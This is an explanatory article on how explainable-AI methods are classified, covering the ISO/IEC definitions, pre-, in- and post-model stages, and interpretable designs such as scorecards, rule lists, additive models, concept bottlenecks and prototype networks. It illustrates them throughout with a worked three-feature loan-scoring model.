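# Classifying explainable AI methods by how they are implemented and by whether they engage users or produce understanding

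## What an explanation method does, and a small example

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to help people understand why an AI system produces its outputs. Its tools are explanation methods, which are procedures that take a model, or at least the ability to send it inputs and observe its outputs, and produce information about the model's behaviour in a form meant for people. Many methods also need a particular case to explain, such as one loan application, and some need the model's training data.

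Explanation methods produce different kinds of output. A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to the model's output. A surrogate model is a simpler model fitted to imitate the one under study. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Other methods produce pictures, sentences or similar past cases.

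The need for such methods comes from how developers make modern models. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and each unit multiplies the signals it receives by numbers called weights and adds up the results. The developers choose the arrangement of units, the training examples and a measure of error, but a training algorithm sets the weights. It starts from initial values and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on the examples. Nothing in this procedure requires a weight, or a group of weights, to match a criterion that a person would recognise. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described the process in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026): "you're sort of growing it". The article reported that every leading AI laboratory now has a team to work out what its own AI is doing.

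Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish two kinds of opacity. Prediction opacity is ignorance of the patterns the finished model relies on. Learning opacity is ignorance of how training produced the model's weights, and it persists even for designers who can watch the whole process. Stein and Raidl attribute it to training's sensitivity to its starting values and data, and to feedback between one adjustment and the next. Because learning depends on these properties, they suspect that some learning opacity cannot be eliminated. Explanation methods mostly address prediction opacity.

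According to *Approaching Principles of XAI*, by Ronge, Bauer and Rathgeber, the interest in explanation is as old as AI research. At first, Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early neural network, as a model to explain the brain, and nobody saw a need to explain the model itself. That need arose with the expert systems of the late 1970s and 1980s, which were programs that applied hand-written rules. MYCIN, which advised doctors on treating infections, answered questions about a consultation by translating its rules into readable text. Critics objected that reciting a rule does not justify it, and later systems tried other approaches. BLAH (1980) used counterfactuals, GUIDON (1982) added 200 tutoring rules to MYCIN's knowledge and tracked which rules a student already knew, and XPLAIN generated its rules from textbook facts and general principles of the domain. Research then nearly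 stopped from the late 1990s until the early 2010s, when neural networks revived it. An expert system's rules were already written and only needed translation, but researchers first have to find the rules in a trained network. By the late 2010s the field was large enough for broad surveys. One of them, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), drew on the social sciences and adopted a definition of interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision".

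### A loan model with three features

The terms of the field are easier to pin down on a model small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a lender's model receives three yes-or-no features of each applicant: high income (I), high debt (D) and stable job (J). Each counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model computes

score = 40 + 10I − 20D + 10IJ

and approves the loan at 50 or more. The product IJ equals 1 only for an applicant with both a high income and a stable job, so a stable job adds ten points for a high earner and nothing for anyone else. Now take an applicant who has all three features. Her score is 40 + 10 − 20 + 10 = 40, and the model rejects her.

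| High income (I) | High debt (D) | Stable job (J) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 40 | reject |
| no | no | yes | 40 | reject |
| no | yes | no | 20 | reject |
| no | yes | yes | 20 | reject |
| yes | no | no | 50 | approve |
| yes | no | yes | 60 | approve |
| yes | yes | no | 30 | reject |
| yes | yes | yes | 40 | reject |

These eight rows cover every possible input to the model. It approves two profiles, both with high income and without high debt. A stable job never changes a decision, although it changes a high earner's score by ten points. Whether the job "matters" depends on whether the explanation is about the score or the decision, and an explanation that doesn't specify which can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Removing the high debt is the only single change that would reverse the rejected applicant's outcome, and it would give her a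 score of 60.

### The main terms

Technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines explainability as a system's capacity to let a particular group of people "comprehend the reasons" for what it does. The same system can therefore be explainable to its developers but not to its customers. Some researchers call this property interpretability, and ISO/IEC does not distinguish between the two terms.

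In the specification, a reason is a rationale, a justification or both. A rationale is information on which the system based its decision. A justification is information sufficient for choosing that decision, whether or not it had any effect on the system. The rejected applicant's high debt is a rationale because it took 20 points off her score. It is also a justification because every profile with high debt scores below 50. Suppose she had also missed several repayments last year, and the lender's written policy is to refuse anyone who has. A loan officer could cite the missed repayments to defend the rejection, but they would be only a justification, because the model has no input for them.

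ISO/IEC defines explanation broadly, counting the expression of either kind of reason as long as humans can understand it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* separates the two more sharply, because there a justification gives reasons why a decision is good and need not explain how the system reached it. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) similarly distinguishes introspective explanations from "post-hoc rationalisation", and places most current XAI systems, to varying degrees, on the side of rationalisation. The difference matters most to someone looking for a fault, because a rationalisation can fit the observed behaviour but have little to do with the defect that caused it.

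ISO/IEC uses "post hoc" more narrowly, to refer only to timing. Somebody builds a post-hoc explanation by analysing a model after its training or development. The explanation need not be a rationalisation. For example, an analyst who resubmits the rejected application without the debt and sees the score rise from 40 to 60 has built a post-hoc explanation that correctly identifies a rationale.

Intrinsic interpretability, by contrast, belongs to the model itself: the model holds its criteria and decision process "in an intelligible way in its structure or content". The loan formula qualifies for anyone at ease with simple arithmetic, who can compute a score mentally. Researchers call an explanation ante-hoc when the developers have designed it into the model in this way, so that the model's own structure supplies it. (ISO/IEC's full taxonomy of methods has further families besides these.)

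Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output, such as "Without the high debt you would have scored 60." A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole, such as "The model approves applicants with high income and without high debt, and nobody else," which holds for all eight profiles. A local finding may not hold for other cases. The stable job was worth ten points to the rejected applicant, but an applicant without a high income would gain nothing from one.

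Methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. A model-agnostic method needs only inputs and outputs. Anyone able to submit all eight profiles could fill in the table above without seeing the formula. With thirty yes-or-no features, there would be more than a billion profiles, so the method would have to use a sample. A model-specific method needs access to one kind of internal structure, as when an analyst reads the effect of high debt directly off the formula. Ronge and colleagues classify LIME and SHAP, which alter the input and measure the change in the output, as fully model-agnostic. They place DeConvNet, which works only on convolutional networks (a design common in image recognition), among the narrow methods. In their view, most methods lie somewhere between, partly because some people use "model-independent" to mean that a method applies to every type of model, while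 others mean that it needs no access to the internals.

### Access to the weights is not understanding

Anyone who can see the loan formula can understand the loan model. Someone who can see inside a trained network may still not understand it, so ISO/IEC splits "black box" into two terms. A closed box is a system from which people can obtain only the outputs, while an opaque box is one without intrinsic interpretability. The loan formula behind a web form is closed to customers but not opaque. If a developer publishes every weight of a large neural network, the network is open but still opaque. ISO/IEC adds that decision criteria are not usually intelligible when they are held in a structure of millions of parameters.

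European law sets a similar standard for what a customer must be told. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated assessment of the customer's credit standing. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the resulting judgment, states that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. It could be appropriate to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. *Explaining Credit Scores*, a legal commentary on the case, adds that even a detailed step-by-step account of the procedure is insufficient. By this standard, the lender could not simply send the rejected applicant its formula, even though the formula is short.

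The court was concerned with lay readers, but two studies from November 2026 tested a large language model, which can take in many thousands of numbers at once. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to play three games and gave the weights of each, about seventeen thousand numbers, to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had no tools and could not run the networks. Astra recovered the layout of the boards well. For a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs. However, it described the player as catching a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to reach the mole and then choose the action "no-op". In a game where an asteroid falls towards a ship that shoots at it, Astra never noticed that the shots came from the ship. It did better once, in one of three runs on a shooting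 game, where it inferred that "up" and "down" must fire because the player never leaves the middle row.

The layout was the easy part, since each weight in the first layer belongs to a known square of the board and a simple heatmap shows a human the same pattern. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, removed most of that help. He gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, but did not tell it what the outputs stood for. Claude's local arithmetic was accurate, and it worked out from stored statistics that training had stopped after about three updates. But it often misidentified what the networks were for. It mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs. Ahmed also reordered the outputs of a network trained on CIFAR-10,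 a standard collection of vehicle and animal pictures. Claude still found the four outputs that belonged together, but it was wrong about every pair of classes it interpreted, which suggests it relied on its memory of the usual order.

Most of Ahmed's conditions ran only once, and neither study rules out that a specialist with good tools could do better. Goworek and colleagues report a case where reading the weights worked. Astra had written the weights of another network itself, to play Breakout, and two language models translated that network back into ordinary program code that chose the same move in all 49,189 game states tested. These models could analyse the weights with Python, so the comparison is uneven. The networks were also very different. Astra had set about 4% of the weights, following a plan with a few explicit rules, while ordinary training sets nearly all of them without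 such a plan. The readers had complete access to the weights in both cases, and this was enough in the case where the weights already contained a design that a reader could recover.

### Two questions about any method

Explanation methods can be classified by how they produce explanations and by how those explanations affect people. An explanation can come from the model's own structure or from later analysis, and analyses differ in how much access to the model they need. An explanation may engage people, who open it, spend time on it and like it. It may also help them understand the model well enough to predict its decisions, say what would change them or spot a mistake, but only a test can establish that it has. No standard scheme combines the two classifications.

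How an explanation method is implemented and whether it engages users or produces understanding are separate questions. The loan formula is ante-hoc and perfectly faithful, meaning it describes exactly what the model computes, but it is of little use to an applicant who does not read algebra. The sentence "your high debt lowered your score" is true and easy to read, but an applicant could find it satisfactory and still not know whether paying off the debt would get her the loan. ISO/IEC accepts that an explanation for such a person may put what she can understand and control ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings, while a developer who wants to improve the system needs an account of the system itself.

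Developers of explanation methods have often not examined the second question. Ronge and colleagues observe that papers tend to state a method's goal broadly and in passing. They argue that only empirical studies with users could prove that a method meets its goal, but that researchers instead count on readers to imagine the benefit once they understand how the method works.

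## Sorting methods by whether they act before, during or after training

Researchers often classify explanation methods by whether they are applied before, during or after training. Pre-model methods examine the data before a model exists. In-model methods shape the model while developers design and train it. Post-model methods analyse the trained model. *The Need for Standardised Explainability* (Benchekroun, Rahimi and colleagues, 2020) proposed this division as a tentative step towards a standard for the field, and many later surveys use some version of it.

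### Before training

Before training, the lender has records of past loans and an outcome to predict, but no trained model. An analyst can plot the records, count the cases in each class and pick out prototypes, which are real cases typical of a larger group. Someone who reads twenty well-chosen loan files may get a fair idea of several thousand. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) also include checks for missing values, duplicates, wrong labels and under-represented groups. They intend most of this work for data analysts and data scientists.

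Such checks can prevent faults that would be harder to find later. Suppose the lender's file has a column recording whether an account went to a debt collector. The column would predict default almost perfectly, but nobody could fill it in for a new applicant. An analyst who measures how strongly each column correlates with default can catch the problem before training begins.

None of this work describes a trained model. As an illustration, the lender in the loan example might have records of 1,000 past loans, 700 of which the borrowers repaid.

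| Borrowers | Repaid, with a stable job | Repaid, without a stable job |
|---|---|---|
| High income and no high debt | 380 of 400 (95%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
| Everyone else | 45 of 100 (45%) | 180 of 400 (45%) |
| All borrowers | 425 of 500 (85%) | 275 of 500 (55%) |

In the loan model, a stable job never changes a decision. An analyst who saw only the bottom row might expect the model to favour borrowers with stable jobs, because they repaid far more often. The other two rows suggest why it doesn't, since within each group a stable job makes no difference to repayment. The gap of thirty percentage points in the bottom row arises because most people with stable jobs also have a high income and no high debt.

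Even the full table does not show what a model trained on these records will do or how it will reach its decisions. The lender could train a second model on the stable-job column alone, and that model might approve everyone with a stable job and reject everyone else. Every figure in the table would still be correct, because the figures do not depend on which model the lender trains.

Facts about data can still help explain a model once somebody has observed how it behaves. Benchekroun and colleagues acknowledge that data exploration does not directly explain a model, but say that an imbalance between classes can help users see why it performs badly on the rare ones. If only 30 of the 1,000 borrowers had defaulted, a model that predicted repayment for everybody would be right 97% of the time and would miss every defaulter. The imbalance would account for this failure, but an analyst would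 have to test the model to discover it. Work on the data can also come after training. According to Paterakis and colleagues, finding wrong labels usually requires a trained model, because the cases it misclassifies are good candidates for checking.

### During training

At the second stage, developers have the data and must choose a type of model and a training objective. In-model methods restrict these choices so that people can read the resulting model. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) counts any adjustment to the model's architecture or training objective as an in-model method. For example, developers can add a penalty for each feature the model uses, which pushes training towards a short formula.

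Developers make the choice, but anyone who can read the model benefits. A loan officer with the lender's formula can work out how many points a stable job adds, which no study of the records could have shown. But the formula doesn't show why training produced a deduction of 20 points for high debt instead of 15, whether high debt makes people default, or whether the records used in training were faulty.

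Other methods belong to this stage because they explain the training process rather than the model. Paterakis and colleagues describe displays that show which settings a training system has tried and how performance changed from round to round. A data scientist can see from a falling error curve that training is making progress, but not what the model relies on. The learning opacity that Stein and Raidl describe also remains, because the curve shows that the weights improved but not why they took the values they did. The audience is also narrow. In a study of 36 people by Zöller and colleagues, which Paterakis and colleagues summarise, only the machine-learning experts benefited from explanations of the learning process.

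### After training

Post-model methods work on a fixed model after training and can give local or global explanations of it. Their users vary more than the users of methods from the earlier stages. The rejected applicant wants to know what would reverse the decision, an auditor wants to know whether the lender treats some group unfairly, and a developer wants to find a bug.

In at least some fields, most research has been on methods that act after training. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* found that most of the papers it covered used such methods, and attributed this mainly to their flexibility and ease of design. *Causality-Inspired Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports a similar imbalance in biometrics, the recognition of people from traits such as faces and fingerprints.

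A post-model explanation is convenient, but it is separate from the model, so it can be wrong about what the model computes. It also can't show how the model would have used information it never received. For example, the lender's formula has no input for missed repayments, so analysing the formula can't show how much weight they would have received in training.

### The ISO/IEC taxonomy

The ISO/IEC specification divides methods by technical approach. The full text costs 204 Swiss francs, but the public contents list outlines the taxonomy.

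| Technical approach | Headings under it |
|---|---|
| Empirical analysis | Fine-grained evaluation; error analysis; analysis-oriented datasets; ablation; known trends |
| Post-hoc interpretation | Local methods; global methods |
| Inherently interpretable components | Legible models; meaningful models; models with explicit knowledge |
| Architecture- and task-driven explainability | Informative features; rich and auxiliary inputs; multi-step processing; rich outputs; rationale-based processing; rationale generation as auxiliary output |

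These approaches do not match the three stages. Error analysis usually means looking for the kinds of cases a model gets wrong, and ablation means removing part of a system to see what changes. Both need a working model, so timing alone would make them post-model methods, but ISO/IEC lists them separately from post-hoc interpretation. The last two rows seem to concern how developers build a system, and the three-stage scheme would put most of their contents in the middle stage. For the lender, an inherently interpretable component might be the scoring formula. A task-driven design might use one program to estimate the applicant's ability to repay and another to compare that estimate with the lender's rules, so that staff could inspect the estimate between the two steps.

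Data explanation's place in the classification is ambiguous because it has its own heading after the methods for the four approaches but isn't in the earlier list of technical approaches. According to the introduction, data analytics tools and fairness frameworks can also help people understand an AI system, but describing and classifying these tools is outside the document's scope.

ISO/IEC deals with timing in a separate clause on the system's life cycle, which it divides into eight stages: inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation, and retirement. A model is first trained during design and development. The three-stage scheme calls all six later stages "post-model", although people need different things from an explanation in each. For instance, a tester looks for errors before release, while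 a customer asks about a decision the system has already made.

The contents list has two headings for each of three of the stages (development, validation and deployment). One is about the explainability component, the part of the system that provides explanations, and the other is about what explainability contributes to the stage. During validation, the lender would check whether the reasons in its rejection letters are accurate. It could also use explanations to look for faults in the loan model.

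In the overview, the life-cycle clause guides the process, and the taxonomy and survey of methods support it. The contents list does not sort the methods by stage. A team would use the taxonomy to work out what kind of explanation it needs, then look for suitable methods. The introduction explains that this need changes because goals vary between people and between stages. Developers may want to fix bugs, users to decide how far to rely on the system, and service providers to show that they comply with the law.

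### A taxonomy of the whole workflow

Paterakis and colleagues base their classification, Holistic Explainable AI, on the workflow. Five of its six components each explain a part of the workflow, and the table shows them applied to the loan model.

| Component | A question about the loan model | Users for such a question |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Are the loan records good enough? | Data analysts, data scientists |
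| Analysis set-up | What is the model meant to predict? | Domain experts |
| Learning process | How did its error change during training? | Data scientists |
| Model output | What small change would reverse this rejection? | Domain experts, data analysts |
| Model quality | For which applicants is it most often wrong? | Data analysts, data scientists |

The sixth component is the communication channel, for which Paterakis and colleagues propose a language-model agent that would collect information from the other five and put it into terms suited to each user. They also provide a bank of 112 questions, which they used to look for gaps in existing software.

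Most of the thirteen earlier surveys compared with the new taxonomy concentrated on explaining predictions. A few also covered data, but the surveys largely neglected the learning process and the reasons for the analysis set-up. The new taxonomy has six components, and both models that people can read directly and post-hoc methods belong to the model-output component. The distinction between ante-hoc and post-hoc methods, which some surveys treat as the main division of the field, is therefore a subdivision of that component.

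The wider view can also explain choices made in the analysis set-up, such as the lender's approval threshold. High debt explains the rejected applicant's score of 40, but her rejection also depended on somebody at the lender setting the threshold at 50. With a threshold of 40, the model would have approved her and accepted five of the eight profiles instead of two. A post-hoc analysis could find the threshold but not the reason for it, because the model doesn't contain that reason. To learn why the lender chose 50, she would need an account of how it weighed lost business against defaults.

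The two taxonomies also differ in what they cover. The Holistic Explainable AI scheme of Paterakis and colleagues includes fairness assessment under model quality, whereas ISO/IEC leaves out fairness frameworks. ISO/IEC's list of stakeholders includes the "AI subject", the person whom a system's decisions affect. The users in the Holistic Explainable AI scheme are domain experts, data analysts and data scientists, so a loan applicant with no special knowledge of lending or statistics fits none of its groups.

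### Are there really three stages?

The three-stage scheme arguably adds little to the distinction between ante-hoc and post-hoc methods. Pre-model methods do not explain a model, as the loan records show, and without them only the other two stages remain. Emamirad, Omran and colleagues (2023), in *A System's Approach Taxonomy for User-Centred XAI*, divide methods into input, process and output levels, which they equate with pre-model, in-model and post-model. They note that this division is similar to asking whether a model is inherently explainable or needs a post-hoc technique. In their comparison, the process level corresponds to the first case and the output level to the second, but the input level has no counterpart.

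Other surveys use or focus on only two stages. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a systematic review that found more than 200 articles proposing new methods, divides methods by "stage" into ante-hoc and post-hoc. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) makes the same division under the heading "implementation stage". *Explainable AI applications in the Medical Domain* (2023) also names data preparation as a stage at which explainability can apply, but concentrates mainly on the other two.

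Surveys that keep the pre-model category disagree about what belongs in it. Benchekroun and colleagues include DeepLIFT because it compares the effects of different inputs, but it can't be used before training because it measures how neurons in a trained network respond. *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) includes the prior design of the model in its pre-modelling stage, where it lists an additive model for a pneumonia problem, a model that describes images and a linear scoring system. Most other surveys would classify at least the additive and linear models as in-model or ante-hoc.

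The objection holds if the purpose is to classify explanations of a model. Paterakis and colleagues effectively accept this, because they define XAI as research on explaining a model's predictions and use a new name for their broader project. The training displays described above are a partial exception. They belong to the middle stage but are not ante-hoc, because they don't make the model's structure readable. However, they also don't explain what the finished model does, so they do little to support the scheme.

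Defenders of the scheme can reply that it has a practical purpose. Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI*, sort methods by stage to give practitioners a roadmap of where and how to add explanations. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2024) uses three stages for similar reasons and to minimise overlap between categories. *XAIR* (2023), a review of earlier reviews, aligns XAI with the software development process. A method's stage shows a project team how late it can choose that method without redoing earlier work.

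If the lender wants its explanations to mention missed repayments as a factor, it has to record them before training, because the model can't use a feature that isn't in the data. If it wants staff to read the reasons directly from the model, it must also choose a suitable type of model before training, and changing its mind later would mean training a new one. It can decide about counterfactual explanations after release, as long as it can still send inputs to the model. A lender that buys a finished model can make only this last choice, unless it raises the other two while negotiating the contract.

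## Explanations designed into the model

A lender that wants its staff to read the reasons for a decision directly from the model can choose from several ante-hoc designs. Each gives the model parts that a person can inspect, such as points, rules, curves, named concepts or example cases. These parts make up the whole computation in some designs and only its last step in others.

### Scorecards

Written out as a table of points, the loan model is a scorecard.

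| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score | 40 |
| High income (I) | +10 |
| High debt (D) | −20 |
| High income and a stable job (IJ) | +10 |
| Needed for approval | 50 |

The model's exact score for any of the eight profiles is the sum of the points that apply. A loan officer can check how many points each item is worth and that no other fact about the applicant affects the score.

Users of a scorecard can see which factors it leaves out. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool used in the US justice system to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. If COMPAS were a scorecard, they would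 see that it had no row for seriousness.

In technical terms, a scorecard is a sparse linear model with whole-number coefficients. "Linear" means that the model multiplies each term by a fixed number and adds the results, and "sparse" means that it has few terms. People have written scorecards by hand since at least 1928, when Burgess published one for parole decisions. Rounding off the coefficients of an ordinary statistical model tends to make it less accurate, so the RiskSLIM algorithm searches directly among whole numbers from −10 to 10. It minimises

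average prediction error + λ × number of non-zero coefficients

where λ is the price of a row. Training adds a row only if it reduces the error by more than λ. One scorecard made this way predicts arrest within three years of release from five items, each worth one point or minus one. A total of −1 means a risk of 11.9%, and a total of 4 means 95.3%.

A scorecard with 200 rows would still be exact, but nobody could keep it in mind. Rudin cites an estimate that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two.

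Correlated features cause a different problem. Suppose the lender adds a feature for having a monthly salary, and in its records this nearly always has the same value as the feature for high income. Training could give 10 points to income and 0 to salary, 5 to each, or 20 to income and −10 to salary. An applicant with the same value for both features would get the same score from all three scorecards, but a reader would draw a different conclusion about salaries from each. Each scorecard would correctly show how it computes scores, but it wouldn't be good evidence about whether people with salaries repay their loans.

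### Rule lists and small trees

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and chooses each question according to the previous answer. A rule list is a simpler version in which the first rule that fits decides the case. The loan model's decisions need only three lines:

1. If the applicant has high debt, reject.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has a high income, approve.
3. Otherwise, reject.

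This three-line list gives the right decision for all eight profiles without mentioning jobs. It would be an ante-hoc explanation if the lender used it to make decisions, and a post-hoc explanation if the lender used the formula and an analyst wrote the list afterwards. In the post-hoc case, the list would leave out the stable job's effect on the score.

Rudin gives an example of a rule list trained on records from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everybody else it predicts no arrest. Readers can apply the list to particular people and find things to object to. For example, they might object that the prediction for a man with no record changes from "arrest" to "no arrest" on his 21st birthday, or that the list never predicts "arrest" for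 a woman with no record.

CORELS, the algorithm behind this list, minimises the share of training cases it gets wrong plus λ times the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. Older algorithms add one condition at a time without looking for the best overall combination, and Rudin warns that they might use 200 conditions where five would be enough. CORELS finds the best list by ruling out large groups of candidates without trying each one, which took less than a minute on the Florida data. Long lists are still hard to read because each rule applies only to people not covered by the earlier rules, so a reader has to work through thirty-nine rules to know whom the fortieth affects.

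### Additive models with pairwise terms

Fixed points suit yes-or-no features. For an income in euros, a generalized additive model uses a curve instead, which gives the number of points for each level of income. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, give the formula for the version that also allows pairs of features to interact, known as GA²M:

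F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here f₀ is a starting value, each fᵢ is a learned curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a learned surface for two features together. The loan model is a small example, with IJ as its only pairwise term. Newer versions build the curves from many small corrections or train a small neural network for each curve. Either way, a reader can plot every curve and look for shapes that make no sense, such as a score that rises with the number of missed payments.

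Thirty features have 435 possible pairs, and correlated features cause the same trouble as on a scorecard. There is also more than one way to divide the points between a curve and a surface. The lender could rewrite its model so that high income earns 15 points instead of ten, and the income-and-job term then adds five points for a high earner with a stable job and subtracts five for one without. Every applicant's score would stay the same, but high income would seem to count for more to someone who looked only at the income term, so the reader has to look at the terms together.

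### Concept bottlenecks

The designs so far need features that already mean something to people. Pixels and fragments of words don't, so a model that reads images or text has to construct its own features. A concept bottleneck model makes some of these features match concepts that people have chosen. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe it as two steps:

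input x → concepts c → output y

The first step, φ, estimates how strongly each concept is present, and the second, ψ, predicts the output from those estimates. Training requires examples with labels for both the concepts and the output. When developers train the two steps together, they can minimise

prediction loss(ψ(φ(x)), y) + λ × concept loss(φ(x), c)

The prediction loss measures errors in the output, and the concept loss measures errors in the concepts. For example, a lender's network might read bank statements, estimate "regular salary" and "missed rent", and calculate a score from those two estimates. A loan officer could compare the estimates with the statements, correct a mistake and see whether the decision changed. The officer still couldn't see how the network got from the statements to "regular salary".

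A concept's label can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable called "sports" that also carries information about gender. Researchers call this concept leakage. It happens because minimising the prediction loss favours any information that improves the output, and a number between 0 and 1 can encode more than its label describes. In the lender's network, 0.91 and 0.94 might both mean "regular salary", while the difference between them encodes information about the applicant's neighbourhood. The second step's arithmetic would still be exact, and an officer could correctly calculate the effect of changing the number without knowing everything it stood for.

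One remedy is to train the second step on the true concept labels instead of the network's estimates, so it can't learn to use hidden differences. But a strict bottleneck also loses any useful information that the chosen concepts don't cover. Gao and colleagues describe two ways to recover some of it. Hybrid models add a side channel that bypasses the concepts, and concept embedding models represent each concept with many numbers instead of one. Both let the network carry more information that no label describes.

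### Prototype networks

A prototype network explains its output by comparing the input with examples. Rudin describes one that identifies birds. During training, it selects parts of the pictures, such as a typical head or throat, as prototypes for each species. It then measures how similar parts of a new picture are to the prototypes, multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each species. For a picture of a clay-coloured sparrow, the network matched the head, throat, feathers and belly to prototypes from other pictures of that species.

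A reader can see the matched parts and how much each contributed, and notice if one shows a branch instead of a bird. The network makes its prediction from these comparisons, so nobody has to reconstruct them afterwards. However, the network also learns how to measure similarity. A high score shows that two throats are similar by that measure, but not whether colour, texture or lighting made them similar.

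### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Her first reason is that an explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful. If it were, it would be equivalent to the original model, which would then be unnecessary. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and users may not know which cases those are.

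A model built to explain another can closely match its outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so an imitation could use race to match the scores even if COMPAS did not use race.

The faithfulness argument is strongest against explanations that imitate the whole model. A narrower statement, such as what the rejected applicant would have scored without the high debt, can be entirely accurate. Rudin considers such counterfactuals insufficient for serious decisions, partly because the smallest change that reverses a decision may differ from person to person. Counterfactuals also don't help a judge or loan officer combine a model's output with facts the model never received.

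She also objects to complicated models on practical grounds. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistyped 1% of these entries, most completed forms would contain at least one error. The three-rule list needs only age, sex and prior offences.

Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. She expects resistance, because a company can charge for each prediction from a secret model but not from a three-rule model that anyone can copy. She also accepts that interpretable models often take more computation, time and expertise to build.

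### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin's proposals depend on whether interpretable models can be accurate enough. A 2016 chart from DARPA, a US defence research agency, depicted more explainable methods as performing worse. Rudin notes that the chart was not based on any data, and calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

Rudin's own evidence comes from tabular data with meaningful features. On the Florida data, the three-rule list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and false predictions. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin believes it would be interpretable if its owner published it, so in the terms used earlier it is closed but perhaps not opaque. A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO is a better test. The organisers asked entrants to build a black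 box that predicted credit default and then explain it. One team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between the interpretable and black-box approaches. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models, then finding and correcting faults in the data, produced larger gains.

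Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect such results. She defines a dataset's Rashomon set as all the models whose accuracy is close to the best. Many different models often fit limited data about equally well, so this set may be large, and a large and varied set probably contains a simple model. The loan formula and its rule list show how this can happen, since they make the same decisions in different ways. By this argument, accurate simple models are likely to exist in many fields, but one isn't guaranteed for any particular problem, and finding it can take a lot of computation.

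Requiring a language model to predict through concepts reduced its accuracy in a small experiment by Madsen and colleagues. They trained two versions of a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. In the first, every prediction had to pass through concepts, some named in advance and some discovered in training. The second had an additional channel for information the concepts missed. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, the first version scored about 31% and the second about 36%. Guessing would score 25%, so restricting the model to concepts removed nearly half of its improvement over chance.

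These results are compatible. When someone has already turned the problem into a table of meaningful features, using a readable model often sacrifices little performance. A language model has to learn its own features, and restricting which ones it can use may remove information it needs.

### Language models with readable parts

In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) replies to Rudin that nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. Researchers have instead tried to make parts of language models readable. In an April 2026 survey, Gao and colleagues call a design intrinsically interpretable if its readable components are part of the main computation, so that changing them changes the output. They sort these designs into five families.

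| Family | What developers build in | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency | Operations with a clear mathematical meaning | Less flexible, slower to train |
| Concept alignment | Internal variables that match human concepts | Less flexible, may need labels |
| Representational decomposability | Separate parts of the representation for separate factors | Difficult to enforce without much supervision |
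| Explicit modularization | Modules, and a router that chooses between them | Complicated to train |
| Latent sparsity induction | Pressure to use few connections or activations | Harder to train, possibly less capable |

The Backpack model, from the third family, gives every word several fixed vectors for its different senses and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of them. A developer can inspect or edit one sense at a time. But the structure alone doesn't always make a model readable. Many large models have a router that sends text to different modules, but developers usually train it to spread the work evenly, not to give each module a recognisable subject. The survey also found that researchers tested most designs only at small or moderate scale.

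#### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI researchers trained small transformers, the usual kind of network in language models, in which most weights are exactly zero. This leaves far fewer connections to trace. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its ability to do the task. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the remaining parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary, dense models with a similar training loss. Removing only the circuit from the full network severely impaired its performance on the task.

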